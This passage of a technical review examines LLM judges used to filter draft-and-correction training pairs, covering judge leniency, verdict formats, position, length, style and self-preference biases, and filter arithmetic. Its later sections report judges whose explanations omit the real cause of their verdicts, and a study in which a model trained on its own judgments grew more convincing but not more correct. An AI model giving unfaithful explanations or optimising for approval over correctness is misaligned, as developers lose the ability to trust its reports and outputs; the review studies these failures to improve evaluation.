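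| Attempts needed | Mathematicians | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.0% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35.0% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49.0% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

Like the mathematicians, both judges found more errors as the problems became harder. But the DeepSeek judge failed only about half as many solutions as the mathematicians did, and the Qwen judge failed about a quarter as many.

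Suppose a pipeline used these judges to filter 1,000 solutions from the hardest group, of which 490 are wrong. The DeepSeek judge would reject 244. Even if every rejection were correct, 246 of the 756 remaining solutions, or 33%, would be wrong. With the Qwen judge, at least 42% would be wrong. A drop from 49% to 33% would be useful, but a developer who trusted the judges' own estimates would greatly underestimate the error rate.

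Only one mathematician marked each solution in the audit, so how often mathematicians would have agreed is unknown, and with 100 solutions per group the human figures could be off by up to ten points. The judges and the mathematicians also marked different samples. Both judges are old, and current models are far better at mathematics, so they would probably catch more errors. The result still contrasts with Jin and Chen's finding that models reject a lot of correct code. A judge may be too strict on one task and too lenient on another, and developers can only find out by having people check a sample from their own pipeline.

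### Stress tests

Developers can also test a judge by altering responses and checking its verdicts. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAND Corporation tool that automates this. A language model rewrites each response in several ways, a second model checks the rewrites, and people can accept, edit or reject them. Some rewrites reverse the correct verdict while keeping the topic and structure. Others change only the layout or wording, so the verdict should stay the same.

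The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on two sets of safety questions, FORTRESS and HarmBench, and on student essays with grades from 1 to 6. The figures show how often the judges gave the expected verdict, averaged over all four:

| Change to the response | FORTRESS | HarmBench | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten so that the correct verdict reverses | 50% | 63% | not tested |
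| Different layout, same words | 73–83% | 50–62% | 35–53% |
| Different words, same meaning | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| None (repeated input) | 83% | 68% | 38% |

The last row casts doubt on Dev and colleagues' conclusion that layout affects judges more than wording does. On essays, the judges did as badly on unchanged copies as on most of the copies with a new layout, so layout can't explain much of the low score. The essay scores also exaggerate the judges' errors, because they count a grade of 4 instead of 5 as a complete miss. In a separate test with essays written to fit each grade, the judges were off by less than half a grade on average.

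The reversed responses are more relevant to corrective pairs because they keep most of the original text but change whether the response is acceptable. On FORTRESS, the judges missed half of these changes. That figure is very rough because each test had only about 10 to 16 items, and some rewrites may not have fully reversed the verdict. The test is inexpensive and easy to copy. A pipeline for medical advice could take replies that experts have approved, change "skip" to "take", and count how often its judge detects the change.

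### The format of the verdict

How developers ask for a verdict also affects the judge's accuracy and the policy it trains. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues published the most detailed comparison of formats for open-ended tasks. They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. The judge, either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the larger GPT-OSS-20B, marked each response against a rubric. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then scored the trained policies on four test sets, giving 16 comparisons for each change of format.

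The standard format was a written critique followed by a yes-or-no verdict, with one criterion per call. The researchers changed one feature at a time:

| Change of format | Effect on the trained policy | Effect on the judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 instead of yes or no | Better in 10 of 16 comparisons | Lower in all 4 settings with GPT-OSS-20B, higher in 3 of 4 with the smaller judge |
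| Critique after the verdict | Best of three critique formats in 12 of 16 | Best of the three in 5 of 8 settings |
| All criteria in one call | Better in 6 of 16 | Lower in 7 of 8 settings |

With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings lowered accuracy but usually produced better policies. With the smaller judge, ratings mostly raised accuracy but produced better policies in only three of eight comparisons.

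Putting the critique after the verdict helped most with the smaller judge. Policies trained with that judge did better in all eight comparisons than when the critique came first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then base its verdict on it. Because a critique written after the verdict can't affect it, any advantage over a verdict with no critique must come from the wording of the prompt, hidden reasoning, or chance. Putting the verdict first also made the judges more likely to mark criteria as met, a drawback for a filter that has to keep bad corrections out.

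Marking all the criteria at once uses fewer calls, but it made the smaller judge more lenient, especially on criteria near the start and middle of the list. It also produced more ties. In one setting, the share of groups in which every response got the same reward rose from 2.6% to 33.8%.

Most differences between policies are small, and many are within one standard deviation of repeated runs. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, switching to ratings moved Qwen3-1.7B from 0.261 to 0.269 on HealthBench and from 0.557 to 0.589 on ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions. For a larger policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the results were similar for ratings and mixed for the rest. Putting the critique last raised scores slightly on three test sets but lowered the score on the fourth from 0.533 to 0.498. The accuracy measure is also uncertain because the correct labels came from three other language models,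 not people.

### How a less accurate judge can train a better policy

GRPO only compares responses to the same prompt, so the scores can be inaccurate as long as better responses score higher. Suppose the policy writes four replies to the capsule prompt, and one criterion is that the reply explains why to skip the missed dose. None explains it properly, but some come closer than others.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Accuracy |
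|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | |
| Judge's yes-or-no verdict | no | no | no | no | 100% |
| Judge's rating | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 80% |

The yes-or-no verdicts are all correct, but the policy can't learn anything from them on this criterion. Every rating is two points too high, which makes the ratings 80% accurate by Zhang and colleagues' formula, which subtracts 10 percentage points for each point of error. The inflated ratings still have exactly the same effect as the reference ratings, because GRPO subtracts the group's average.

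The same reasoning applies to corrective pairs if the judge scores both the draft and the correction and the pipeline compares the scores. A judge that overrates both by the same amount still ranks them correctly. If the pipeline instead accepts every correction that scores 5 or more, the inflated scores let replies 3 and 4 through.

Ties probably don't fully explain Zhang and colleagues' results. When GPT-OSS-20B judged Qwen3-1.7B's medical responses without a critique, all the rewards were identical in 38.8% of groups, compared with 6.2% when it wrote a critique first. Yet the two resulting policies scored almost the same on HealthBench, at 0.262 without critiques and 0.261 with them. If losing the training signal from tied groups mattered that much, the policy trained without critiques should have scored clearly lower.

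A judge's accuracy on a benchmark is an imperfect guide to its value in training, but accuracy still matters. Ratings with random errors, or ratings that reward the wrong quality, would reorder the four replies and train the policy in the wrong direction.

### Using a judge to guide revision

Zhang and colleagues also used judges to improve responses without training. In the simplest method, the policy wrote several responses and the judge picked the best. With four responses to choose from, the selected response scored on average 7.8 points higher than a single attempt, and with 40 it scored 17.2 points higher.

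Their revision method is closer to a corrective pipeline. The judge read the question, the response and the rubric, then chose one to three general instructions from a list of eight, such as checking factual claims or covering every part of the request. In a separate call without the rubric, it turned these instructions into specific feedback, which the policy used to revise its response once. Scores rose in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. Feedback from Qwen3-30B-A3B was more helpful than feedback from GPT-OSS-20B every time.

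This supports using a judge's critique to write corrections, but the judge chose its instructions after reading the same rubric that the final grader used, so the policy received hints about what would score well. The baseline was also the original response, not a revision made without feedback, so part of the gain may come from a second attempt.

Feedback from a judge that lacks necessary information can do harm. In one experiment in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge saw each response with a version of the user's request that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had rewritten. Responses revised using this judge's feedback scored 13.9 points below a control with no feedback, and only slightly above responses revised using feedback from a judge that saw the response alone. The harm appeared with judges from two model families, but the benefit of well-informed feedback depended on the judge.

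### Trained judges age as policies improve

Some developers train a judge for the task, because a small trained judge can match a much larger general model. But the judge's training data comes from particular policies, and those policies improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well judges perform on responses from newer models in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*.

One study divided nine models into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. Each training pair contained a right and a wrong solution by the same model. The study then trained three judges, each in three ways, on pairs from either the weak or the strong group. A verdict counted as accurate only if the judge chose the right solution in both orders of presentation.

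Judges seem to do best on the kind of responses they were trained on. All nine judges trained on weak models' solutions were less accurate on strong models' solutions, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Eight of the nine judges trained on strong solutions did worse on weak ones, which suggests that the first result isn't simply due to strong solutions being harder to judge. Training on strong solutions instead of weak ones improved accuracy on strong solutions by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

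In a corrective pipeline, the policy changes after every round, so a judge trained on its first drafts may slowly become less reliable. The change over a few rounds is probably much smaller than the gap between the weak and strong groups. Further training on newer responses removed roughly half or more of the drop in all three judges that Singh and colleagues tested this way. New questions were a bigger problem than new responses, with accuracy up to 10.2 points lower on questions absent from training than on familiar ones. All of these results concern questions with known answers, and it is not yet known whether judges of prose become less reliable in the same way.

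*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that a newer version of a judge model can rank responses differently, so adding or subtracting a constant doesn't recover the old scores. The paper recommends running both versions on a fixed set of examples before switching. If the rankings differ, a pipeline would need to judge its stored pairs again before mixing them with new ones.

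## Biases of LLM judges and their effect on corrective pairs

A judge's random mistakes add noise to the labels, but a biased judge's mistakes favour one kind of response, which in a corrective pair will often be the correction.

A draft and its correction differ in predictable ways, unlike the two responses in a selected pair. A prompt in chronological order puts the correction second. The correction is often longer and more polished, a model from the judge's own family may have written it, and the prompt may call it "revised". A judge that favours any of these features will tend to approve corrections whether or not they improve the draft. This is an inference from studies of individual biases, as there seems to be no published measurement of their combined effect on how judges compare drafts with corrections.

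### A worked example

Suppose a pipeline has 100 drafts, each paired with a correction, and 70 of the corrections are improvements. The judge decides 80 pairs correctly on their merits. In the other 20, it always chooses the response shown second, regardless of quality, and half of those 20 corrections are improvements. Only corrections that the judge prefers go into the training set.

| How the pipeline presents each pair | Corrections accepted | Accepted but no improvement | Improvements lost |
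|---|---|---|---|
| Correction always second | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Random order | 70 | 5 | 5 |
| Both orders, disagreements dropped | 60 | 0 | 10 |

When the correction always comes second, the judge approves all 20 pairs that it decides by position, and 12.5% of the corrections it accepts are false positives. This share would be the same with 10,000 pairs.

Random order halves the number of false positives, but the remaining errors don't cancel out because the pipeline discards pairs where the judge wrongly favours the draft and trains on those where it wrongly favours the correction. If the pipeline kept every pair and trained on whichever response the judge preferred, it would have five wrong labels in each direction. Asking the judge in both orders removes all the false positives in this example, but it doubles the number of calls and loses ten good corrections.

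If the judge instead decides the same 20 pairs by length, and every correction is longer than its draft, all three methods accept 80 corrections, including 10 false positives, because the judge picks the longer response in either order. Swapping the order only helps with biases that depend on order.

### Position

Position bias is a judge's tendency to choose a response because of its position in the prompt. It is the easiest bias to separate from quality, because swapping two responses can't change which one is better. If a judge picks the same position in both orders, at least one of its verdicts doesn't reflect quality.

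Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarize 200 science articles from *The Guardian*, then asked four judges to compare summaries of nearly equal length. When the judges had to pick a winner, they chose the same place in both orders on 24% to 53% of pairs. Which place they favoured depended on whether the article came before or after the summaries:

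| Judge | Article before: first place twice | Article before: second place twice | Article after: first place twice | Article after: second place twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

In seven of the eight cases, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. A prompt for the capsule example might show the two replies and then the leaflet, which would put the correction next to the leaflet and so favour it. Moving the leaflet above the replies could reverse the bias, so a developer can't assume that a judge will favour the same position when the prompt changes.

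A judge's position bias may also change with the task. *BayesJudge* (2026), which compares human and LLM judgments, partly on summaries, reports 908 pairs on which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order of the responses. In 794 of them, the model chose the response shown second in both orders, and in only one did it choose the response shown first in both. But on MT-Bench, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports that the same model's choices were only about four percentage points from an even split between the first and second positions.

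Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, some of them released in 2026. On MT-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.4 points from an even split between the first and second positions, GPT-5.4 was 8.3 points away, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B was 19.2 points away. This measure can hide inconsistency, because a judge that wrongly favours the first position as often as the second gets a perfect score. A more informative measure was the share of verdicts that changed with the order, which had a median across 16 judges of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent on the harder benchmark, so position bias may be a fairly small problem for the strongest judges. For long responses, however, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 chose the same position in both orders, and therefore different responses,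 on 55.6% of pairs in one dataset.

Many corrections are only slight improvements, so corrective pairs could be particularly vulnerable to the inconsistency that Brocai and Becker found on pairs close in quality. Similar wording seems to matter less than similar quality. In Zarei and colleagues' experiment, the pairs on which judges contradicted themselves were barely more alike in wording than the others, but all the pairs were so similar that the experiment could have missed a larger effect.

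The standard remedy for position bias is to ask the judge in both orders and keep only consistent verdicts. Zarei and colleagues also let judges call two summaries equal, but judges then gave conflicting verdicts more often in six of eight settings, partly because they switched between naming a winner and declaring a tie. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never declared a tie, yet its disagreement between orders rose from 53% to 70% when the article came first.

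Combining three changes worked better. The judges assessed informativeness, consistency, coherence and fluency separately, wrote an analysis before each verdict, and could declare a tie. Disagreement between orders fell by 44% to 65% compared with judging the same criteria without the analysis or the tie option. In seven of eight settings, it was also lower than when the judges simply had to choose between whole summaries.

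This method produces few clear winners, which is a drawback for a corrective pipeline. The same summary won in both orders in 9% to 29% of comparisons, compared with 47% to 76% under forced choice. Many of the lost pairs may have had no meaningful difference, in which case losing them is a benefit. The researchers collected no human labels, so they could show that the judges became more consistent but not that they became more accurate.

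### Length

Length bias is a preference for longer responses beyond what their content justifies. It is hard to measure because the extra words may be useful. Zarei and colleagues found that the longer of two summaries won 74% of decided pairs, even though winning summaries were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. After they made the lengths nearly equal, the longer summary won 57%. The drop probably reflects both less bias and the loss of any real advantage from the extra detail.

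Another approach is to estimate the effect of length statistically while holding other features constant. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) did this for 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. Length had no significant effect on human experts' preferences. Two of the four LLM judges, Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-30B, strongly preferred longer answers, whereas Skywork-Critic-70B, a model trained specifically as a judge, showed almost no such preference.

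Norman and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that length bias has become much less of a concern. For all 21 judges, they report a correlation of less than 0.011 between verdicts and differences in length on MT-Bench. That figure looks too low. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, could predict 62% of human preferences on MT-Bench from length alone, so judges that agree with people on more than three quarters of the pairs should show some correlation with length even if they have no bias. Norman and colleagues also warn that they used only one prompt, so their result is not strong enough to justify ignoring length.

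LLMBar, a benchmark that Mukherjee and Sitaram also used, shows how badly a preference for surface features can mislead a judge. Its adversarial part contains pairs in which the worse response looks better. On these pairs, fifty open-weight judges (models with public parameters) agreed with the human labels only 48.3% of the time. Averaging over both response orders lowered agreement to 45.6%, because position bias had been hiding some of the length bias. Always choosing the shorter response would have been right 79.9% of the time. These pairs are deliberately extreme, but they confirm that swapping the order doesn't fix length bias and can expose more of it.

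Length bias is probably a serious problem for corrective pairs, because revisers tend to add text. If a reviser leaves the bad advice in the capsule reply and adds two sentences about storing antibiotics, a judge that favours length could accept the revision as an improvement, whichever version comes first.

Telling the judge to ignore length is the easiest remedy, but it seems to have little effect. When Hou and colleagues added such an instruction, at least 97% of each judge's verdicts stayed the same. Mukherjee and Sitaram told six judges to ignore both length and position, and average accuracy across four benchmarks rose from 56.8% to 61.7%.

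Controlling the text itself works better. Zarei and colleagues used a program to count the words in each summary. If the count was more than 10% from the target, the program reported the difference and the model tried again, up to 100 times. GLM-4.5-Air met the target on its first attempt only 7% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B did so 60% of the time. With the program's feedback, all but four of the 800 summaries eventually met it.

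A corrective pipeline could use the draft's length as the target, but some corrections ought to be longer, such as one that explains why to skip the missed capsule. A strict limit might force the reviser to remove the explanation or something else of value. Repeated rewriting can also change the content, so the judge should assess the final version.

### Style and confident tone

A judge can also favour stylistic features such as formatting, citations or a cheerful tone. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) separated style from quality by having a model alter a response while keeping its meaning and correctness. In one test, the model added an invented book citation to the worse of two responses. If a judge then changed its verdict, it must have been responding to the citation.

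Hou and colleagues found a preference of this kind in real answers. With length and content held constant, an answer whose range of sources was one standard deviation wider was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win with human experts and 5.2 to 7.5 points more likely to win with the LLM judges. The judges had less reason to reward the sources because, unlike the experts, they could not open them. Judges also differed in how they treated the total number of citations. Skywork-Critic-70B penalized a higher total by 12.8 points, compared with 3.5 for the experts, but two other judges showed no clear preference.

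Polish is more relevant to corrections because language models produce it easily. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), a study of models that revise their own text, found that revision could make text more fluent and easier to understand without improving its quality. A judge that rewards fluency would accept many such revisions. Judging each criterion separately should help, since the pipeline could then accept only corrections that win on accuracy or usefulness.

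There seems to be little direct evidence on whether LLM judges favor a confident tone. The study of edited scientific claims described earlier found that judges were better at noticing when a claim became broader than when it became more certain, so a judge may fail to penalize a correction for overstating the evidence. Changing "you should probably skip the missed capsule" to "skip the missed capsule" improves the reply because the leaflet is clear, but would make it worse if the leaflet were ambiguous. Ye and colleagues' method could measure this bias by making hedged replies sound confident without changing their facts and counting how many verdicts change.

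### Preference for the judge's own text

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own responses more than their quality justifies. Counting how often a judge picks its own response doesn't measure this, because a strong model's responses may be better.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to solve this problem by comparing only responses of similar quality. Twenty models answered 100 general requests, and two other models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each model then judged its own answers against equal ones by other models, with each pair shown in both orders. As a baseline, the researchers measured how often the same judge consistently chose a given response from a pair, neither of which it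 had written.

| Judge | Chose its own response in both orders | Baseline | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Kimi-Dev-72B | 12.5% | 24.2% | −11.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight of the 20 models significantly favoured their own text, and nine significantly favoured other models' text. More capable models were not reliably fairer.

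The method has two weaknesses. Its definition of equal quality depends on two LLM judges, although human experts agreed with their classification on 79.8% of a deliberately difficult sample. The baseline is also less useful than Yang and colleagues suggest. Either of the two other responses can serve as the "given" one, so the baseline mostly measures how consistent the judge is when the order of the responses changes. It doesn't show whether LongCat-Flash-Chat favours its own text because it wrote it or because of a style it would favour from any model. This distinction hardly matters for a corrective pipeline, because LongCat-Flash-Chat would probably favour its own corrections in either case.

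The researchers had judges choose the better response separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took a majority vote. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

Two other studies from 2026 found no self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200. All ten then scored the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. Seven gave higher average scores to their own selections, but the other models often agreed. Kimi K2.6, for example, rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the rest, and most other judges also rated them highly.

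After the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. This figure excludes two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. With them included, the average was 0.18, but another analysis of all ten judges that let the effect vary by judge found no significant self-preference.

The study is convincing evidence that raw comparisons exaggerate self-preference. It is weaker evidence about prose, because a judge might favour its own writing for the stylistic features that the experiment removed.

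The other study, *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, June 2026), is closer to corrective pairs. It tested whether models resist corrections to their own drafts. Four mid-sized models wrote responses to prompts with exact requirements, such as using only capital letters or including a certain word. For each of 85 faulty drafts, a program confirmed that an edit fixed a violation without causing another. Then either the model that wrote the draft, in the same conversation, or a different model, in a new conversation, accepted or rejected the edit.

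The models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of these good edits, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points has a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so there is no sign that models were more likely to reject good edits to their own drafts. A small effect is still possible, and the comparison is less precise because some models in the new conversations were much stricter than others.

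These results don't necessarily conflict. Yang and colleagues compared free text on questions where quality was partly a matter of taste, whereas Guey and Bougault had a program, not a model, check each edit against exact requirements. Bias can affect a judge's choice more when the judge can't easily tell which response is better, as will often happen with corrections to advice or essays. So self-preference probably remains a risk for open-ended tasks, though raw comparisons overstate it and many models have the opposite bias.

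The effect of self-preference also depends on which model writes the correction and which one judges it. If the policy revises its own draft and then judges the result, self-preference should have little effect, because the policy wrote both texts. If a stronger model revises the draft and judges the result, self-preference favours the correction. If the policy judges a stronger model's correction, self-preference favours the draft, and the pipeline loses good corrections. With a judge like Claude Sonnet 4.5, which favoured other models' text, the last two effects would be reversed. No study seems to have tested these combinations on corrective pairs.

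### Preference for related models' text

A judge can favour text written by a different model if the two are related. This bias, called preference leakage, arises when the judge and the model that writes the training data belong to the same family, or when one learned from the other's output. In a corrective pipeline, the reviser writes the training data. If one GPT model revises a Llama policy's drafts and another GPT model judges the results, the judge may favour the corrections because a related model wrote them. The policy then learns some of the reviser's style, so a related judge might also overrate the trained policy in the final evaluation.

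The nearest evidence comes from image captions. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 multimodal models caption 4,500 images and score their own and one another's captions. After adjusting for caption quality and for how high each judge tended to score, they found that all 12 models gave their own captions higher scores. Some models also gave higher scores to captions from their own family, as LLaVA-1.5 did for other LLaVA models. The researchers suspect that shared components and overlapping training data caused the bias within families. They didn't test judges on a reviser's corrections, and most of their models were small, so the size of the effect on text corrections is unknown.

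Developers can reduce the risk by choosing a reviser and a judge from different families. Koyama and colleagues also combined the scores of several judges, which reduced the bias without making the scores less accurate. A panel of judges from one family would probably be less effective, because they could all be biased towards the same reviser.

### Labels that reveal authorship or revision

Authorship labels can bias a judge even when the text doesn't reveal who produced it. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told each judge that a selection of story elements was "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". They used both labels on the same selections, so quality couldn't explain any difference.

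Judges scored work an average of 0.43 points out of 7 higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. All ten judges showed the effect, but in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 gave higher scores to work labelled as its own, GPT-5.5 gave lower scores to work labelled as another model's, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did both.

The effect was smaller for research proposals, where the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered feasibility scores. In an early pilot by Guey and Bougault, however, models accepted almost the same share of good edits to "a draft you wrote" (44.3%) as to another model's draft (43.5%). That pilot had only 11 drafts, so it is only weak evidence against Chae and colleagues' result.

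A 0.43-point shift would decide a pair that the judge would otherwise score equally. The labels favour the draft if the policy is the judge and the prompt contrasts "your draft" with "another model's revision". They favour the correction if the reviser is the judge and the prompt describes the correction as the judge's own.

Calling a text "revised" may itself affect its score. Ye and colleagues use the term refinement-aware bias for cases where a judge scores a text differently because the text is presented as a refined version. *BiasScope* (2026), a paper on detecting judge biases automatically, gives the example of telling a judge that experts have polished a text. This may be the bias most specific to corrective pairs, but the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) described research on it as limited, and there still seem to be no clear figures for recent models.

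In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached false dates to pairs of responses and then swapped the dates. Judges tended to favour a response dated 2025 over one dated 1950. Swapping the dates changed how often GPT-4o chose the first response by 30 percentage points on factual explanations and 16 on creative writing. For Claude 3 Haiku, the change on creative writing was 71 points. A judge that favours a newer date might well favour "version 2" over "version 1", although the version labels are less extreme than the dates and the judges in this study are now old.

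The obvious remedy is to hide the labels by calling the responses A and B, starting a new conversation for the judge, and removing phrases such as "Here is the improved version" from the correction. To measure the effect of the labels, developers can show the judge the same pair twice, marking the correction as revised the first time and the draft as revised the second. Any change in the verdict must come from the label or from random variation, and repeated calls would show how much the verdict varies at random.

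### Explanations that leave out the real cause

A judge's explanations are a poor guide to these biases. Marioriyad and colleagues counted how often judges mentioned the false labels in their explanations. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 70B never mentioned the dates, in either the factual or the creative writing task. Gemma-3-27B mentioned them in 46% of its explanations for the factual task but in none for creative writing, where swapping the dates still shifted its choices by 31 points. Judges also tended to favour responses labelled as human over those labelled as a language model's, but their explanations almost never mentioned this.

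*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tested five small open models with false labels and found that they substantially rewrote their explanations even when they reached the same verdict as without labels. When the researchers revealed the true labels, the models changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases.

In Guey and Bougault's study, when authors rejected good edits to their own drafts, 38 of their 39 stated reasons pointed to a supposed flaw in the edit, and only one expressed a preference for the original. These may have been the real reasons, but a biased model could have given the same ones, which makes the finding harder to interpret. Inaccurate explanations can also misdirect revision. If a judge prefers a reply because it is longer but says it is clearer, a reviser that follows this explanation may try to fix something that was already clear.

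### Looking for bias inside the judge

Researchers can examine an open-weight judge's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Mukherjee and Sitaram did this to find out where biases arise and whether they could remove them.

Position bias came partly from a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Switching off the most important ones reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, while switching off randomly chosen heads reduced it by about 3%. Switching off heads identified on one benchmark also reduced the bias on others by 51%.

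Length bias corresponded to a direction in the judges' activations. Removing this direction changed the measured bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight overcorrection, but the judges agreed with people no more often than before. Removing a bias doesn't necessarily improve a judge, since the judge still has to recognize which response is better.

The activations often contained information about quality that the verdicts did not reflect. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input, to predict which response people preferred. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the judges' verdicts were right 45.6% of the time, the probe was right 84.6% of the time. Some of the probe's accuracy came from learning that shorter responses usually win on that benchmark. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, accuracy fell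 to 68.6%, well above the 50.7% they got by training on shuffled labels.

A probe could therefore work well for corrective pairs, where length and polish are likely to mislead the judge. Policies trained on the probe's labels also outperformed policies trained on the judge's verdicts in four of five comparisons, and matched them in the fifth. But the probe gave little or no advantage on benchmarks where length was a poor guide to human preferences. It also needs access to the judge's activations and some human labels from the same kind of data. A few hundred labelled corrective pairs might be enough, since Mukherjee and Sitaram used 256 labels in one comparison. However, they didn't test drafts and their corrections.

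## Checking a correction before it enters the training set

Without a known answer, which PACE has, a filter can rely only on a judge's opinion. It needs to reject corrections that only look better than the draft, and still accept enough good ones to train on.

### The arithmetic of a filter

Suppose a reviser corrects 1,000 drafts, and 60% of the corrections are real improvements. A judge accepts 90% of the real improvements and 30% of the rest, which makes 540 good pairs and 120 bad ones, so 82% of the accepted pairs are right. A developer could add a second judge with the same error rates and keep only the corrections that both judges accept. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes:

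| Filter | Real improvements accepted | Other corrections accepted | Accepted pairs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| One judge | 540 | 120 | 82% |
| Two judges, independent errors | 486 | 36 | 93% |
| Two judges, errors correlated at 0.4 | 508 | 70 | 88% |
| Two judges, identical errors | 540 | 120 | 82% |

The calculation is easier with odds. If a judge accepts a share t of the real improvements and a share f of the rest, its approval multiplies the odds that a correction is good by t/f, which is 3 here. The odds start at 600 to 400, or 1.5, and rise to 4.5 after one judge approves and 13.5 after two independent judges do. A stricter judge can reject more pairs without making the accepted ones more reliable. If it accepted 30% of the real improvements and 10% of the rest, the ratio would still be 3 and 82% of the accepted corrections would still be good, but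 only a third as many pairs would remain.

The quality of the training set depends as much on the reviser as on the judge. If only 30% of the reviser's corrections were improvements, 56% of the pairs accepted by the same judge would be right.

### Judges that share mistakes

Real judges are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli took their majority answer as the truth. A standard formula from survey research converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, φ, into an effective number of independent votes:

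effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this is 2.18. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On RewardBench, where the judges chose the better of two responses, the panel scored 92.7% and its best member 95.5%. Using judges from different developers helped very little, and the highest error correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Choosing judges from different families may still reduce preference leakage, but it doesn't make their errors independent. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors slightly more alike.

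A strict filter would require a unanimous verdict instead of a majority. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. When they disagreed, the majority was wrong 37% of the time. Unanimous verdicts are therefore more reliable, but requiring them discards two thirds of the data.

These correlations may be somewhat too high, because when a benchmark label is wrong, all the judges that answer correctly appear to make the same error. Li, Miao and colleagues (*JEV-as-a-Judge*, 2026) had a person recheck 26 factual answers on which two very different judges had both contradicted the benchmark. In 24 cases, the evidence did not support the benchmark's label. But judges also share mistakes when the correct answer is beyond dispute, as in grade-school mathematics.

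### Answers that convince a judge without being right

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied what happens when a model trains on its own judgments. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school mathematics problems, then judged them without seeing the correct answers. Zhou paired answers the model had accepted with answers it had rejected, trained the model on these pairs with DPO, and repeated the cycle. Zhou used the correct answers only to measure the results, and deliberately kept the model's accuracy low with a compact response format that left it little room to reason.

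Training raised the judge's pass rate from 0.72 to 0.94, but true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. In one run, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 65% to 91%, while the share of correct answers it accepted stayed at about 96%. The ratio t/f defined above therefore fell from about 1.5 to less than 1.1, so the judge's approval was almost no evidence that an answer was correct.

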